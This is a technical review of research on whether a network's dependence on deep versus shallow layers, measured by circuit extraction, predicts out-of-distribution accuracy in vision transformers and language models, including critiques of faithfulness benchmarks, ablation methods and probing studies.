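This is Chebyshev's inequality, and it would hold for any bounded score, including a useless one. It implies that a ranking by estimated CAS approaches the ranking by true CAS as the number of domains $M$ grows. When the gap between models is small, many domains are needed. If $m$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the bound is $4/M$, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% takes 40 domains, while PACS provides three for training.

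The step from CAS to accuracy assumes that if one model has higher OOD accuracy than another, it also has higher average CAS. Banerjee and colleagues say that they don't prove this. They argue that a model with perfect accuracy on every domain must keep its class circuits similar across domains and distinct from each other, but no model in the experiments is perfect. For real models, the support is the observed correlation of 0.88. The assumption is therefore a good approximation, but some pairs of models probably violate it, since a score that satisfied it exactly would have a correlation close to 1. This means the theorem adds little to the experiments as evidence that CAS predicts accuracy.

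The source of the OOD accuracies is also unclear. The main text describes training each model on all but one domain and testing it on the remaining one, but a footnote says that the true accuracies come from the repository of DomainBed, a public test suite for domain generalisation. Banerjee and colleagues may have run DomainBed's code on their own models, which would be fine. But if they used published results, the accuracies belong to different networks from the ones whose circuits they extracted, and the correlation compares training recipes instead of individual models. This matters more because they report a clear lead for IRM over ordinary training, while DomainBed is best known for showing that carefully tuned ordinary training does about as well as such specialised objectives. Publishing each model's measured accuracy alongside its CAS would resolve the question.

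### What depth adds to prediction

CAS and CSS both predict accuracy without dividing a network into shallow and deep parts. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, CAS has slightly higher rank correlations than DDB on ViTs, with 0.91 against 0.89 on PACS, 0.83 against 0.79 on Office-Home and 0.74 against 0.63 on DomainNet. If these figures come from the 12 ViTs in the pool, there are too few models for any of the differences to mean much.

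All the ViTs in the study started from the same frozen, ImageNet-pretrained network. If the DDB figures come from these ViTs, the case for DDB is stronger, because differences in pretraining can't explain the correlation of 0.79 on Office-Home, though the training objective still could.

CAS also draws its circuits mostly from later layers. In ResNet-50, the circuits cover only the three blocks of the last stage, and in the other convolutional networks, only the last few layers. In the ViT, they cover blocks 4, 8 and 11 of twelve. Good predictions from these circuits show that late layers contain enough information to rank models, but they don't show whether shallow layers would do as well, because the method leaves most of them out.

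*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a simpler measure. It calculates how much each channel of a convolutional layer contributes to the score for a picture's true class, then takes the cosine distance between these contributions and the average for that class in training. The measure doesn't compare layers. In VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet models, the correlation between this distance and the generalisation gap was mostly above 0.8. Part of that relationship follows from the definition, because the contributions add up to roughly the score for the true class, so a misclassified picture will tend to have an unusual pattern. The method also needs the true labels, which a monitoring system doesn't have.

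Nobody seems to have tested directly whether depth improves these predictions. Peng and colleagues could do so by using their existing circuits to compute CSS separately for shallow and deep edges. If deep edges alone predicted accuracy as well as the whole circuit on all four datasets, and shallow edges did not, depth would matter within a single model as well as between models. If each half worked on some datasets and failed on others, the contradictory layer patterns would look like a real difference between kinds of shift, rather than just the result of fitting 78 numbers to a few dozen domains.

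## Whether circuit measurements of depth can be trusted

DDB and CSS are both calculated from estimated edge weights. If the estimates are poor, a network that seems to depend on its deep layers may do most of its computation in earlier layers. Even accurate weights can be misleading, because ablating a connection doesn't always show what the intact network computes.

### How to test a circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained ViT, so researchers can't check edge weights against a right answer. Instead, they test a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well its edges reproduce the network's behaviour on their own:

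1. Rank all the edges by weight.
2. Keep the top fraction $k$ and ablate the rest.
3. Compare the network's output with that of the intact network.
4. Repeat this for many values of $k$ and average the results.

Let $\mathrm{KL}(C_k)$ be the divergence between the intact network's class probabilities and those of the circuit $C_k$, and $\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)$ the divergence after ablating every edge. A natural score for step 3 is

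$$f(C_k) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(C_k)}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit no better than an empty one. The average distance from perfect faithfulness is then

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

Suppose a circuit scores 0.5 with a quarter of the edges, 0.8 with half of them, and 1 with three quarters or all of them. Its average distance from 1 over those four sizes is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.175. Averaging over sizes stops researchers from reporting only the size at which their method looks best.

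### The benchmark of extraction methods

The supplement to *Inside-Out* compares five extraction methods, one of them in two variants, with a random choice of edges. These are their average distances from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better:

| Method | Color-MNIST, small ViT | Color-MNIST, ViT-Base | Waterbirds, ViT-Base | ImageNet, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.555 | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
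| Information flow routes | 0.724 | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.585 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.466 | 0.095 | 0.271 | 0.360 |
| Attribution patching | 0.332 | 0.103 | 0.299 | 0.376 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.452 | 0.076 | 0.327 | 0.381 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.567 | 0.063 | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.300 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.102 |

Peng and colleagues used the input variant of integrated gradients for the rest of their work because uniform gradient sampling takes too much computation. On ImageNet, the input variant covers 56% of the distance between the score for random edges and a perfect score, while uniform gradient sampling covers 86%. The supplement describes the two methods' faithfulness as comparable, but this understates the difference, since the input variant's remaining distance to a perfect score is more than three times as large.

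The input variant was the best method for coloured digits with a ViT-Base, but it was no better than random edges with the small ViT. The DDB results all come from ViT-Bases, so the failure on the small ViT may not apply to them.

Edge activation patching ablates each edge separately and measures the effect, which is essentially how *Inside-Out* defines an edge's weight. In all three tests on a ViT-Base, it did slightly worse than the input variant, which only estimates that effect. Estimation error is therefore probably not the main problem. More likely, measuring edges one at a time misses those that matter in combination. Uniform gradient sampling ablates many edges at once, which may explain its lead on Waterbirds and ImageNet.

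The scale of these scores is somewhat uncertain. The supplement's formula for $f$ has a 1 in its denominator where it should have the intact network's own divergence, which is 0. A related score, the average of $f$ itself, reaches 2.03 in one test, although $f$ can't exceed 1 in the corrected formula. The comparison between methods should still hold if the benchmark scored them all the same way.

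### What this means for DDB

The benchmark tests DDB only indirectly, because DDB sums the weights of many edges instead of picking the top ones. A method could rank the edges within each layer badly and still get the layer totals right. It could also rank edges fairly well but halve the weight of every shallow edge, which would raise DDB by ln 2, or 0.69.

An error like that doesn't affect the ranking of models if it is the same for all of them, so the ranking is more reliable than any statement about how many times more a given network depends on its deep layers. The error could affect the ranking if the method's accuracy differed between networks, for example between pretrained ViTs and ones trained from random weights. The benchmark doesn't compare networks by their pretraining, and it uses none of the three datasets on which Peng and colleagues tested DDB.

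The supplement does not report DDB values recomputed with uniform gradient sampling. Recomputing them for even a few dozen of the existing ViTs would show whether the choice of method matters. If both methods ranked the models in nearly the same order, the poorer faithfulness of integrated gradients would be a minor concern.

Integrated gradients also did badly in a test on language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the method with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and measures the effects again after each removal. In the four largest models, circuits from ACDC had accuracies of 88% to 96%, while circuits of the same size from integrated gradients had accuracies of 2% to 15%. The paper attributes this to scoring each edge independently, which can produce a set of edges that don't connect into a working path. This is less of a problem for DDB, which uses every edge.

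### Different circuits with the same function

The main experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a circuit can change when the computation stays the same. In its word-copying task, a language model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four as the five conditions. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

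In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from the extraction rather than the words. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined edges, while two from the same band shared only 38.5%.

To find out what the differing edges do, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own band, so these edges were hardly specialised. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state for a word from one band with its state for a word from another. The four larger models then gave the answer that matched the new state at least 94% of the time.

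In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. The paper attributes this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the gap reversed in four of the five models.

The tests can also detect real differences in mechanism. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

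These results make it harder to conclude from a changed circuit that the network now works differently. If a ViT's circuit for sketches differs from its circuit for photographs, the network may recognise sketches in another way, or it may have several interchangeable paths, and a small change in the pictures may determine which of them get the highest weights. The rank version of CSS seems especially vulnerable to this problem because it counts weak edges as much as strong ones. In the copying task, the edges unique to one band were mostly weak, close to the cut-off or beyond it.

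The comparison with images is imperfect. Unlike ACDC, CSS doesn't prune edges, so its results may be more stable. Distribution shift also lowers accuracy on images, whereas word frequency barely affected it in the four larger models. But lower accuracy doesn't prove that the mechanism has changed, since the same mechanism may work poorly on unfamiliar images.

Researchers could test this by running a ViT on sketches with only the edges from its photograph circuit. If it performed as well as it does with only the edges from its sketch circuit, the difference between the two circuits would not be evidence that the ViT uses a different mechanism for sketches. The supplement to *Inside-Out* doesn't report such a test.

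### Using circuits only for prediction

People who use circuit change to predict accuracy can reply that they don't need to know what the change means. The abstract of *Inside-Out* describes the paper's goal as a "reliable and label-free proxy metric", and a proxy only has to correlate with accuracy. Random variation between extractions would normally weaken such a correlation, so it can't easily explain a strong one.

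Banerjee and colleagues provide some of the best support for this reply. On PACS, their circuit-based score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy. Of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits, centred kernel alignment reached 0.58 and the other two reached 0.23 and 0.14.

The reply is convincing for ranking models on familiar benchmarks, but someone who relies on it can't also use the circuits to argue that failures begin in shallow layers, because that is a claim about mechanism. The reply also gives less reason to trust an alarm under a new kind of shift. If a hospital's new slides changed a network's circuit the way rare words do, without much effect on accuracy, the result could be a false alarm.

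### How a transcoder can hide a deep computation

Some circuit methods can get the depth of a computation wrong even when they reproduce the network's output perfectly. A transcoder is a simpler model trained to imitate a network's feedforward module using rarely active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to all later layers as well. Researchers trace circuits through the transcoder instead of the original network.

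*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a small network whose workings the researchers set by hand. It computes

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b) \;\mathrm{AND}\; (c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons,

$$e = \phi(a-b-1), \quad f = \phi(b-a-1), \quad g = \phi(c-d-1), \quad h = \phi(d-c-1),$$

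where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0; if they are equal, both are 0. The second layer computes $\phi(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true. The answer therefore takes two steps.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone reading the circuit from this transcoder would conclude that the network needs only one step.

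The training objective favours features that write to several layers, because it penalises active features but adds little to the penalty when an already active feature writes to more layers. If the penalty is proportional to the length of the combined output vector, a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

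Evidence from real language models is less certain, because their true circuits are unknown. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that can write only to their own layer did not have this imbalance.

A transcoder can be misleading even when it covers only one layer. A post on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, argues that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs but compute them by a different mechanism. Its example is a single layer that computes absolute values with two neurons.

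Edge ablation avoids this error because it changes the original network instead of replacing it with another model. In the Boolean network, if we replace the first layer's signals to the second with their averages, the second layer always outputs 0 and the network misses all four true cases. If we ablate the direct connection from the inputs to the second layer, the output doesn't change. Together, these results show that the network computes its output in two steps.

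However, edge ablation can make a simple computation look deep. A ViT's classifier reads only the classification token, so an attention head has to move any information from the patches into that token. Suppose layer 2 detects the texture of grass and a head in layer 10 copies the result into the token. The variant of DDB that counts only direct connections to the output would attribute the result to layer 10, although that layer only copied it. The variant that counts connections throughout the network should partly correct for this, since it also includes the connection from layer 2 to layer 10.

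### Averages that no picture produces

The value that replaces an ablated signal can also distort the result. In the Boolean network, $e + f$ is always 0 or 1, but its average is 0.5, which the second layer never receives in normal use. A ViT has the same problem. The average of a head's output over thousands of pictures may not resemble its output for any of them, and training hasn't prepared the later layers for it. A large change in the network's output may then come from the unusual average rather than from the loss of an important signal.

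In the copying task, the result depended heavily on what replaced the signals in the ablated edges. In the largest model, adding a band's unique edges to the common ones raised accuracy by 76 percentage points when the replacements were signals from another prompt, 14 points when they were averages, and less than half a point when they were zeros.

This could affect depth scores in particular. A strange signal in layer 2 passes through ten more layers of a ViT-Base, which may amplify it, while one from the last layer goes straight to the classifier. Networks that amplify strange signals would then seem to depend heavily on shallow layers. The same amplification might also make them do badly on unfamiliar pictures. DDB would still predict OOD accuracy, but partly because it measured how fragile a network is. No experiment seems to have tested this.

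Żukowska and colleagues take the replacement signals from pictures with the object removed, instead of using averages. These pictures look plausible, so they should disturb the network less. But the background is the same in both versions, so an edge that carries only background information will seem unimportant. If a model recognises waterbirds by the water, this method could miss the shortcut that causes the failure. Signals from other, randomly chosen pictures would keep the network in familiar states and also change the background.

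### When later layers compensate

Other parts of a network can also compensate for an ablated component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work on language models in which backup attention heads contributed more after researchers ablated an important head. This is known as the Hydra effect.

Compensation would bias depth scores toward deep layers, because only later layers can make up for an ablated signal. Suppose ablating either a network's shallow edges or its deep edges would change the output by 0.4 if nothing compensated, so DDB should be 0. If later layers make up for three quarters of the loss from the shallow edges, the measured effect of those edges falls to 0.1, and DDB rises to ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. The network would seem to depend four times as much on its deep layers as on its shallow ones, although in normal use it relies on both equally.

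The measurement correctly shows that removing the shallow edges changes the output little, but it misdescribes what the intact network does. If good pretraining gives ViTs more backup paths, some of the link between DDB and OOD accuracy could come from redundancy rather than depth. The evidence for backup heads comes from language models, so how much ViTs compensate for removed edges is an open question.

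Parallel paths cause a related error even if no component changes its behaviour. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough on its own, ablating one of them has no effect, so both get a weight near zero. Adding the two weights doesn't correct the error, because the sum is still near zero.

Ablating groups of edges would avoid this error. For example, researchers could ablate all direct connections from the first four layers to the output at once, then do the same for the last four layers, and compare the effects. Each test needs only one extra run of the network per batch of pictures, so it would take far less compute than estimating 11,000 separate weights. If the effect of ablating a group were much larger than the sum of its edge weights, the network would have backup paths that DDB misses. If models with a high DDB also depended more on the last four layers in this test,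 the case for DDB as a measure of depth would be much stronger.

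## Whether the findings about deep layers contradict each other

*Inside-Out* reports that ViTs that depend mostly on deep layers do better on new domains. Yet in many networks, a new classifier does better on unfamiliar pictures when it uses the output of an earlier layer instead of the last one. Both findings can be true of the same networks, because the first compares models and the second compares layers within one model. They conflict only over what would happen if someone made a model rely more on its last layers.

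### Two models for which both findings hold

Suppose we train two ViTs on photographs of the seven PACS classes and test them on sketches. We also train a new classifier on a middle layer of each network, again using only photographs. The numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on deep layers | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dependence on shallow layers | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DDB | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 | ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 |
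| Accuracy on sketches, middle layer | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on sketches, output | 75% | 50% |

Model A, which depends more on deep layers, generalises better than the other model, but its middle layer does better than its output. It leads by 30 points at the middle layer and loses 5 points in its late layers, which leaves a 25-point lead at the output. The other model would rank higher only if A lost more than 30 points in its late layers.

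A can depend this heavily on layers that lower its accuracy because its own classifier takes the last layer's output as input. Those layers therefore affect the answer whether they help or not. If A's last layer turned some correctly recognised sketches into errors, ablating it would change the output for those sketches and add to A's dependence on deep layers.

The example also shows why a measure of late losses can't rank models by itself. On the main measure that Harun and colleagues use, the share of OOD accuracy retained, A scores 75/80, or 94%, and B scores 100%, so A has a weak "tunnel" by their categories and B has none, although A is clearly the better model. They therefore use a second measure as well, which multiplies ID and OOD accuracy after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from each. If both models score 95% on photographs, and we take OOD accuracy at the output,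 then with seven classes

$$\text{A: } (0.95 - 0.14)(0.75 - 0.14) \approx 0.49, \qquad \text{B: } (0.95 - 0.14)(0.50 - 0.14) \approx 0.29.$$

### How much models and layers differ

In real ViTs, too, the differences in accuracy between models can be much larger than the loss from using one model's last layer instead of its best location. The six starting points in *Inside-Out* average between 20.1% and 69.5% on new PACS styles, a range of almost 50 points. Odonnat and colleagues gained at most about 10 points, and usually far less, by picking the best location in each pretrained vision model over the end of the last layer. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different datasets, but in a pool as varied as the one in *Inside-Out*, losses of this size would hardly affect the correlation between DDB and OOD accuracy.

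Losses in the late layers could matter more among similar models. The four strong starting points differ by less than 4 points on PACS, so losing a few points could change their order. This is another reason to compute the correlation separately for each starting point.

Late losses are larger in some other networks, such as the ResNets with shortcuts that Uselis and Oh tested. But a comparison by Harun and colleagues suggests that networks with larger late losses also generalise worse. Adding random crops and flips to the training pictures raised the share of OOD accuracy that remained at the end of the network. It also raised the second measure from 0.15 to 0.25 on average, though part of that increase may come from better ID accuracy.

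This suggests one explanation for both bodies of evidence. Training on varied data may keep the late layers useful for unfamiliar pictures. Such a network could then depend heavily on its late layers and still generalise well, while a network trained on narrow data would lose more in those layers. A high DDB would then be a sign of good training, and a small loss in the late layers of a high-DDB network would not be surprising. Harun and colleagues didn't measure dependence, so the link between varied training and DDB is still a guess.

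### What the output uses and what a probe can read

Banerjee and colleagues point out that two networks can have nearly identical penultimate-layer activations on training-domain images but compute them along different paths, and behave very differently on a new domain. They prove that no measure based only on activations can distinguish networks that differ only in their internal paths. A linear probe uses only activations, so it can't show which earlier components the output depends on.

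Probes can still detect a failure despite this limitation. If two networks share a final classifier and their penultimate activations also match on sketches, they will give the same answers for sketches. Any difference in their accuracy on sketches must therefore appear in those activations, where a probe could find it.

A probe may also use vectors that don't affect the network's own answer. Odonnat and colleagues average the vectors of all the image patches and leave out the classification token, because one of their model families has no such token. A supervised ViT's classifier uses only that token. No information can move from the patches to the token after the last layer's attention module, so the patches' final vectors can't affect the answer. Pretraining therefore didn't optimise those vectors to be useful, yet they are the input to the study's usual probe.

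That may be one reason the supervised ViT gained most from probing elsewhere. Its average gain was 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 to 2.4 for the other three models of the same size, whose pretraining also uses the patches' final vectors. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the smaller study, *Layer by layer, module by module*, the probes read the classification token and the last layers still got worse as the distribution shift grew.

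### Where "deep" begins

Some of the conflict arises because studies use the word "deep" differently. In probing studies, an "intermediate" layer is often any layer before the last one, so it can be close to the output. *Inside-Out* presumably counts only the last fraction τ of the layers as deep and the first fraction τ as shallow. Under that rule, the seventh of ViT-Base's twelve layers, at about 60% of the depth, is neither shallow nor deep at τ = 0.3 but is deep at τ = 0.5.

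The table applies the same rule to layers from the probing experiments, although most of these come from convolutional networks, on which nobody seems to have tested DDB:

| Layer | Position | Group at τ = 0.3 | Group at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the last layer on Waterbirds, ResNet | 7 of 8 | Deep | Deep |
| Better than the last layer on CelebA, ResNet | 5 of 8 | Neither | Deep |
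| Layer at 60% depth, ViT-Base | 7 of 12 | Neither | Deep |
| Start of the tunnel, VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 | 7 of 19 | Neither | Shallow |
| Best for new classes, ViT fine-tuned on 15 classes | First third | Mostly shallow | Shallow |

On Waterbirds, then, an "intermediate" layer that works better than the last layer can still count as deep under DDB. The version of DDB that counts only direct connections to the output predicts OOD performance about equally well for every τ from 0.2 to 0.5, and less well at 0.1, where only the last layer or two count as deep. Because it works whether or not the middle layers count as deep, its success doesn't show that dependence on the very last layers is what matters.

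### New classes and new styles

The last two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with a preference for deep layers, but both come from tests with new classes. PACS tests familiar classes in a new style, which may not require the same information. Most of the OOD datasets that Harun and colleagues used also have new classes, though ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, is an exception.

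But new classes can't explain all the losses in late layers. In Uselis and Oh's zero-shot tests, which kept the classes the same, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10-C in every network, including a ViT. On CIFAR-100-C, the gain was about 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the ViT.

The gains were at most about 2 points for changes of style, and the gain on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, was 0.91 points. Late losses therefore seem small for the kind of shift closest to PACS.

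An earlier disagreement about ViTs also depended on the test data. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers were best in language models and in a vision model that generates images piece by piece, but that the last layer was best in other vision transformers. They attributed the difference to the pretraining method. *Layer by layer, module by module* points out that they tested the vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' pretraining data. On images less like the pretraining data, the last layers of an ordinary ViT also did worse than intermediate layers.

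How accuracy changes with depth also varies from model to model. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) measured accuracy by layer for 72 combinations of dataset and architecture, and found that no single layer was best for all of them. On pictures of food and scenes, supervised transformers levelled off or declined in their late layers, while CLIP kept improving. On cars, flowers and aircraft, three supervised transformers peaked around the last quarter of the network, while CLIP improved sharply at the very end.

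If losses in late layers largely determined which models generalise, CLIP should have an advantage over supervised ViTs. The averages in *Inside-Out* are mixed. Networks that began from CLIP score about 3 points higher than those from supervised pretraining on new PACS styles and 2 points higher at new Terra Incognita locations, but 3 points lower on slides from new hospitals. This is a weak test because training on those datasets may have changed the networks' depth profiles.

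### Measuring both in the same networks

No published study seems to have measured both dependence and probe accuracy layer by layer in the same networks. Banerjee and colleagues come close. They compared circuits and activations in one pool of 48 models and found that circuits predicted OOD accuracy better than activations did, but they didn't break down either measurement by depth.

*Layer by layer, module by module* and *Inside-Out* both use an 86-million-parameter ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is one of six starting points in *Inside-Out*. Networks trained further from that starting point are among the better generalisers on PACS. Without further training, though, the last layers of such a ViT perform worse than earlier ones on very noisy pictures. This kind of model looks a lot like Model A, although its DDB isn't published.

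The missing measurements would not take much work. Peng and colleagues trained only the final classifier in half of the networks in *Inside-Out*, so the OOD accuracy of those networks is already the accuracy of a probe on the last layer. For PACS, they would need to add probes on the 11 earlier layers of six frozen networks for each of the four training styles, which comes to 264 probes. Doing the same for the 288 fully trained networks would take another 3,168. The total is less than half of the 8,604 probes that Harun and colleagues trained.

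With both measurements, researchers could check whether DDB predicts OOD accuracy best among networks whose late layers lose little, and whether a high DDB becomes a disadvantage when the loss is large. Neither comparison would establish causation, but a correlation that reversed between the two groups would be hard to explain by pretraining alone.

### The conflict that remains

Suppose we change a network to rely more on its last layers for its answer, while keeping its pretraining, training pictures and ID accuracy the same. OOD accuracy should rise if deep layers encode content that survives a change of domain, as *Inside-Out* proposes, and fall if the last layers discard such content. The fall should be larger for pictures that differ more from the training data, because Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer moved earlier as corruption became more severe. If varied pretraining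 explains both findings, relying more on the last layers should make little difference by itself.

The views also disagree about the opposite change:

| Change to the network | Deep layers carry what new domains need | Last layers discard it | Pretraining explains both findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely more on the last layers | OOD accuracy rises | It falls, most under strong shifts | Little change |
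| Remove the last layers and train a new classifier on ID data | It falls | It rises, most under strong shifts | It rises mainly after narrow pretraining |

Uselis and Oh in effect tried the second change, because using an intermediate classifier removes every later layer. They compared it with a new last-layer classifier trained on the same data, so retraining a classifier can't by itself explain the intermediate classifier's gains. The results favour the view that late layers discard useful content when the network has a shortcut or the pictures are corrupted. For changes of style, the gains are too small to support much of a conclusion.

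But removing the last layers doesn't necessarily make a network rely on shallow ones. If we cut a 12-layer ViT down to eight layers, layers 7 and 8 become its deep layers at τ = 0.3, and the shortened network could still have a high DDB. A network may do best when it relies on layers well past the first few but before the last few. This would reconcile the case against relying on the first layers in *Inside-Out* with the case against relying on the last ones in the probing studies.

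The best depth could also depend on the shortcut. Relying more on late blocks might help on sketches but hurt on CelebA, where Tsoy and Konstantinov found that those blocks encode most of the gender shortcut.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by extending the proposed experiment that penalises a ViT for direct dependence on its first few layers. They could penalise a second copy of the same ViT for direct dependence on its last few. If only the first penalty improved accuracy on sketches, that would support the explanation in *Inside-Out*. If only the second did, that would support the view that the last layers discard information that is useful in new domains. If both did, the layers in between would be the best to rely on, and a single ratio of deep to shallow dependence would be too crude to identify them.

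## Whether the contrast holds in language models

Nearly all the evidence that links depth to OOD accuracy comes from image classifiers. Language models also have stacked layers, but they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of choosing from a short list of classes. Several experiments suggest that their late layers often go wrong on new kinds of input, but no one seems to have tested whether language models that depend more on deep layers generalise better.

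### What late layers do and what counts as new

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a language model have little influence on what later layers compute, but matter for the output and mostly refine next-token probabilities. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) similarly reports that early layers predict common tokens and later layers replace them with ones that fit the context.

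A language model may therefore depend heavily on its deep layers simply because it has to choose a word. If so, a high DDB would be less informative for a language model than for an image classifier. The training objective may matter more than the difference between text and images, since Skean and colleagues found the same decline in the last layers of a vision model that generates images piece by piece.

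A "new domain" can also mean many things for text, such as longer inputs, new combinations of known facts, or a new subject. Large models are trained on so much text that it's hard to know what is new to them. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *At the Edge of Understanding* by training a small model only on stories without typos. When every word in a test story had a typo, the model's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more features than usual. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, misspelling 5% of the words in exam questions cut accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. But their method for detecting unfamiliar text worked about equally well from any layer, so it gives no sign of a contrast between shallow and deep layers.

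### The generalization ridge

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, measured how much each layer reveals about the correct next token. They fine-tuned four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. In their most controlled task, a model reads nine numbers and predicts the tenth. The numbers rise in equal steps and wrap around at a fixed limit, called the modulus. With a modulus of 5 and a step of 2, for example, the sequence 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 continues with 4. The modulus was always 13 in training, and the OOD test used other values.

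To measure a layer's "predictive information", they collect its vector $z_i$ for the last token of each example $i$, scale the vectors to length 1, and compute how similar each pair is:

$$(G_Z)_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2\right).$$

They rescale this matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and build a second matrix, $G_Y$, from the vectors of the correct next tokens. The entropy $H(G) = -\mathrm{tr}(G \log G)$ is zero if all the vectors are identical and grows as they spread out. The predictive information is

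$$I(Z;Y) = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_Z \circ G_Y),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, again with rescaling. The result is high if examples with similar vectors also tend to have similar answers.

The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The accuracies, in per cent, come from stopping at a layer and predicting the answer from its output:

| Layer | Predictive information | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
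|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2 | 52.7 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2 | 50.0 |

Chang and colleagues find that predictive information peaks at layer 10, and they call this peak the generalization ridge. Over the last two layers, in-distribution accuracy rises by 40 points while out-of-distribution accuracy falls by 7. They conclude that the final layers memorise training patterns at the expense of generalisation. Predictive information also peaked before the final layers in the other models and tasks.

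The accuracies support this conclusion better than the information measure does. Layers 6 and 12 have almost the same predictive information, yet the model answers none of the test questions correctly from layer 6 and 72% of all of them from layer 12. This may be because the last layer's vectors all point in similar directions. Both $H(G_Z)$ and the predictive information would then be close to zero, even if small differences between the vectors determined the answer.

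It's also unclear whether the late layers memorise. With a modulus of 13, there are 13 possible starting numbers and 12 possible steps, so the 10,000 training examples contain at most 156 different sequences. A model could memorise all of them or learn to count modulo 13, and in either case it would make errors when the modulus changes.

### Turning layers up and down

Chang and colleagues also changed how much each layer contributes. They froze the fine-tuned model and multiplied what each layer adds to the residual stream by a trainable factor $\beta_\ell$, which starts at 1:

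$$z^{(\ell)} = z^{(\ell-1)} + \beta_\ell \cdot \mathrm{block}^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

When the factors learned from ID data, the final layers got relatively high values. When they learned from OOD data, the final layers got lower ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training the factors on OOD data:

| Model | Task | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
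| GPT-2 Small | Number sequences | 100.0 → 71.8 | 39.3 → 65.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Family relations | 95.8 → 97.9 | 28.7 → 32.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice | 98.1 → 80.0 | 4.2 → 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 95.0 → 67.6 | 0.0 → 21.1 |

Only 12 numbers changed in GPT-2 Small, so the frozen network must already have contained most of what it needed for the other moduli. The remaining results are weaker. In the family task, the OOD stories require longer chains of relations than the training stories, and the gain of 4 points is about one standard deviation. The two multiple-choice models are tested OOD on the family task, where they have to answer with a word like "grandmother" instead of a letter from A to E. Turning down layers that had learned to produce letters would help even if those layers had memorised nothing.

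This experiment is still the closest anyone has come to changing how much a network relies on its last layers and measuring the effect on new data. The result favours the view that the last layers discard useful content, at least for number sequences. But the factors changed at every depth and were trained on labelled OOD examples, and ID accuracy fell by 28 points. Turning down only the last two layers, without using OOD labels, would be a cleaner test.

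### Memorised text

Research on memorised text gives some independent support for the idea that late layers memorise. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) disabled attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, disabling attention in a single layer sharply reduced word-for-word repetition of training text, with almost no loss on standard benchmarks, for many of the layers in the last quarter of the network. Disabling attention in early layers harmed general performance much more.

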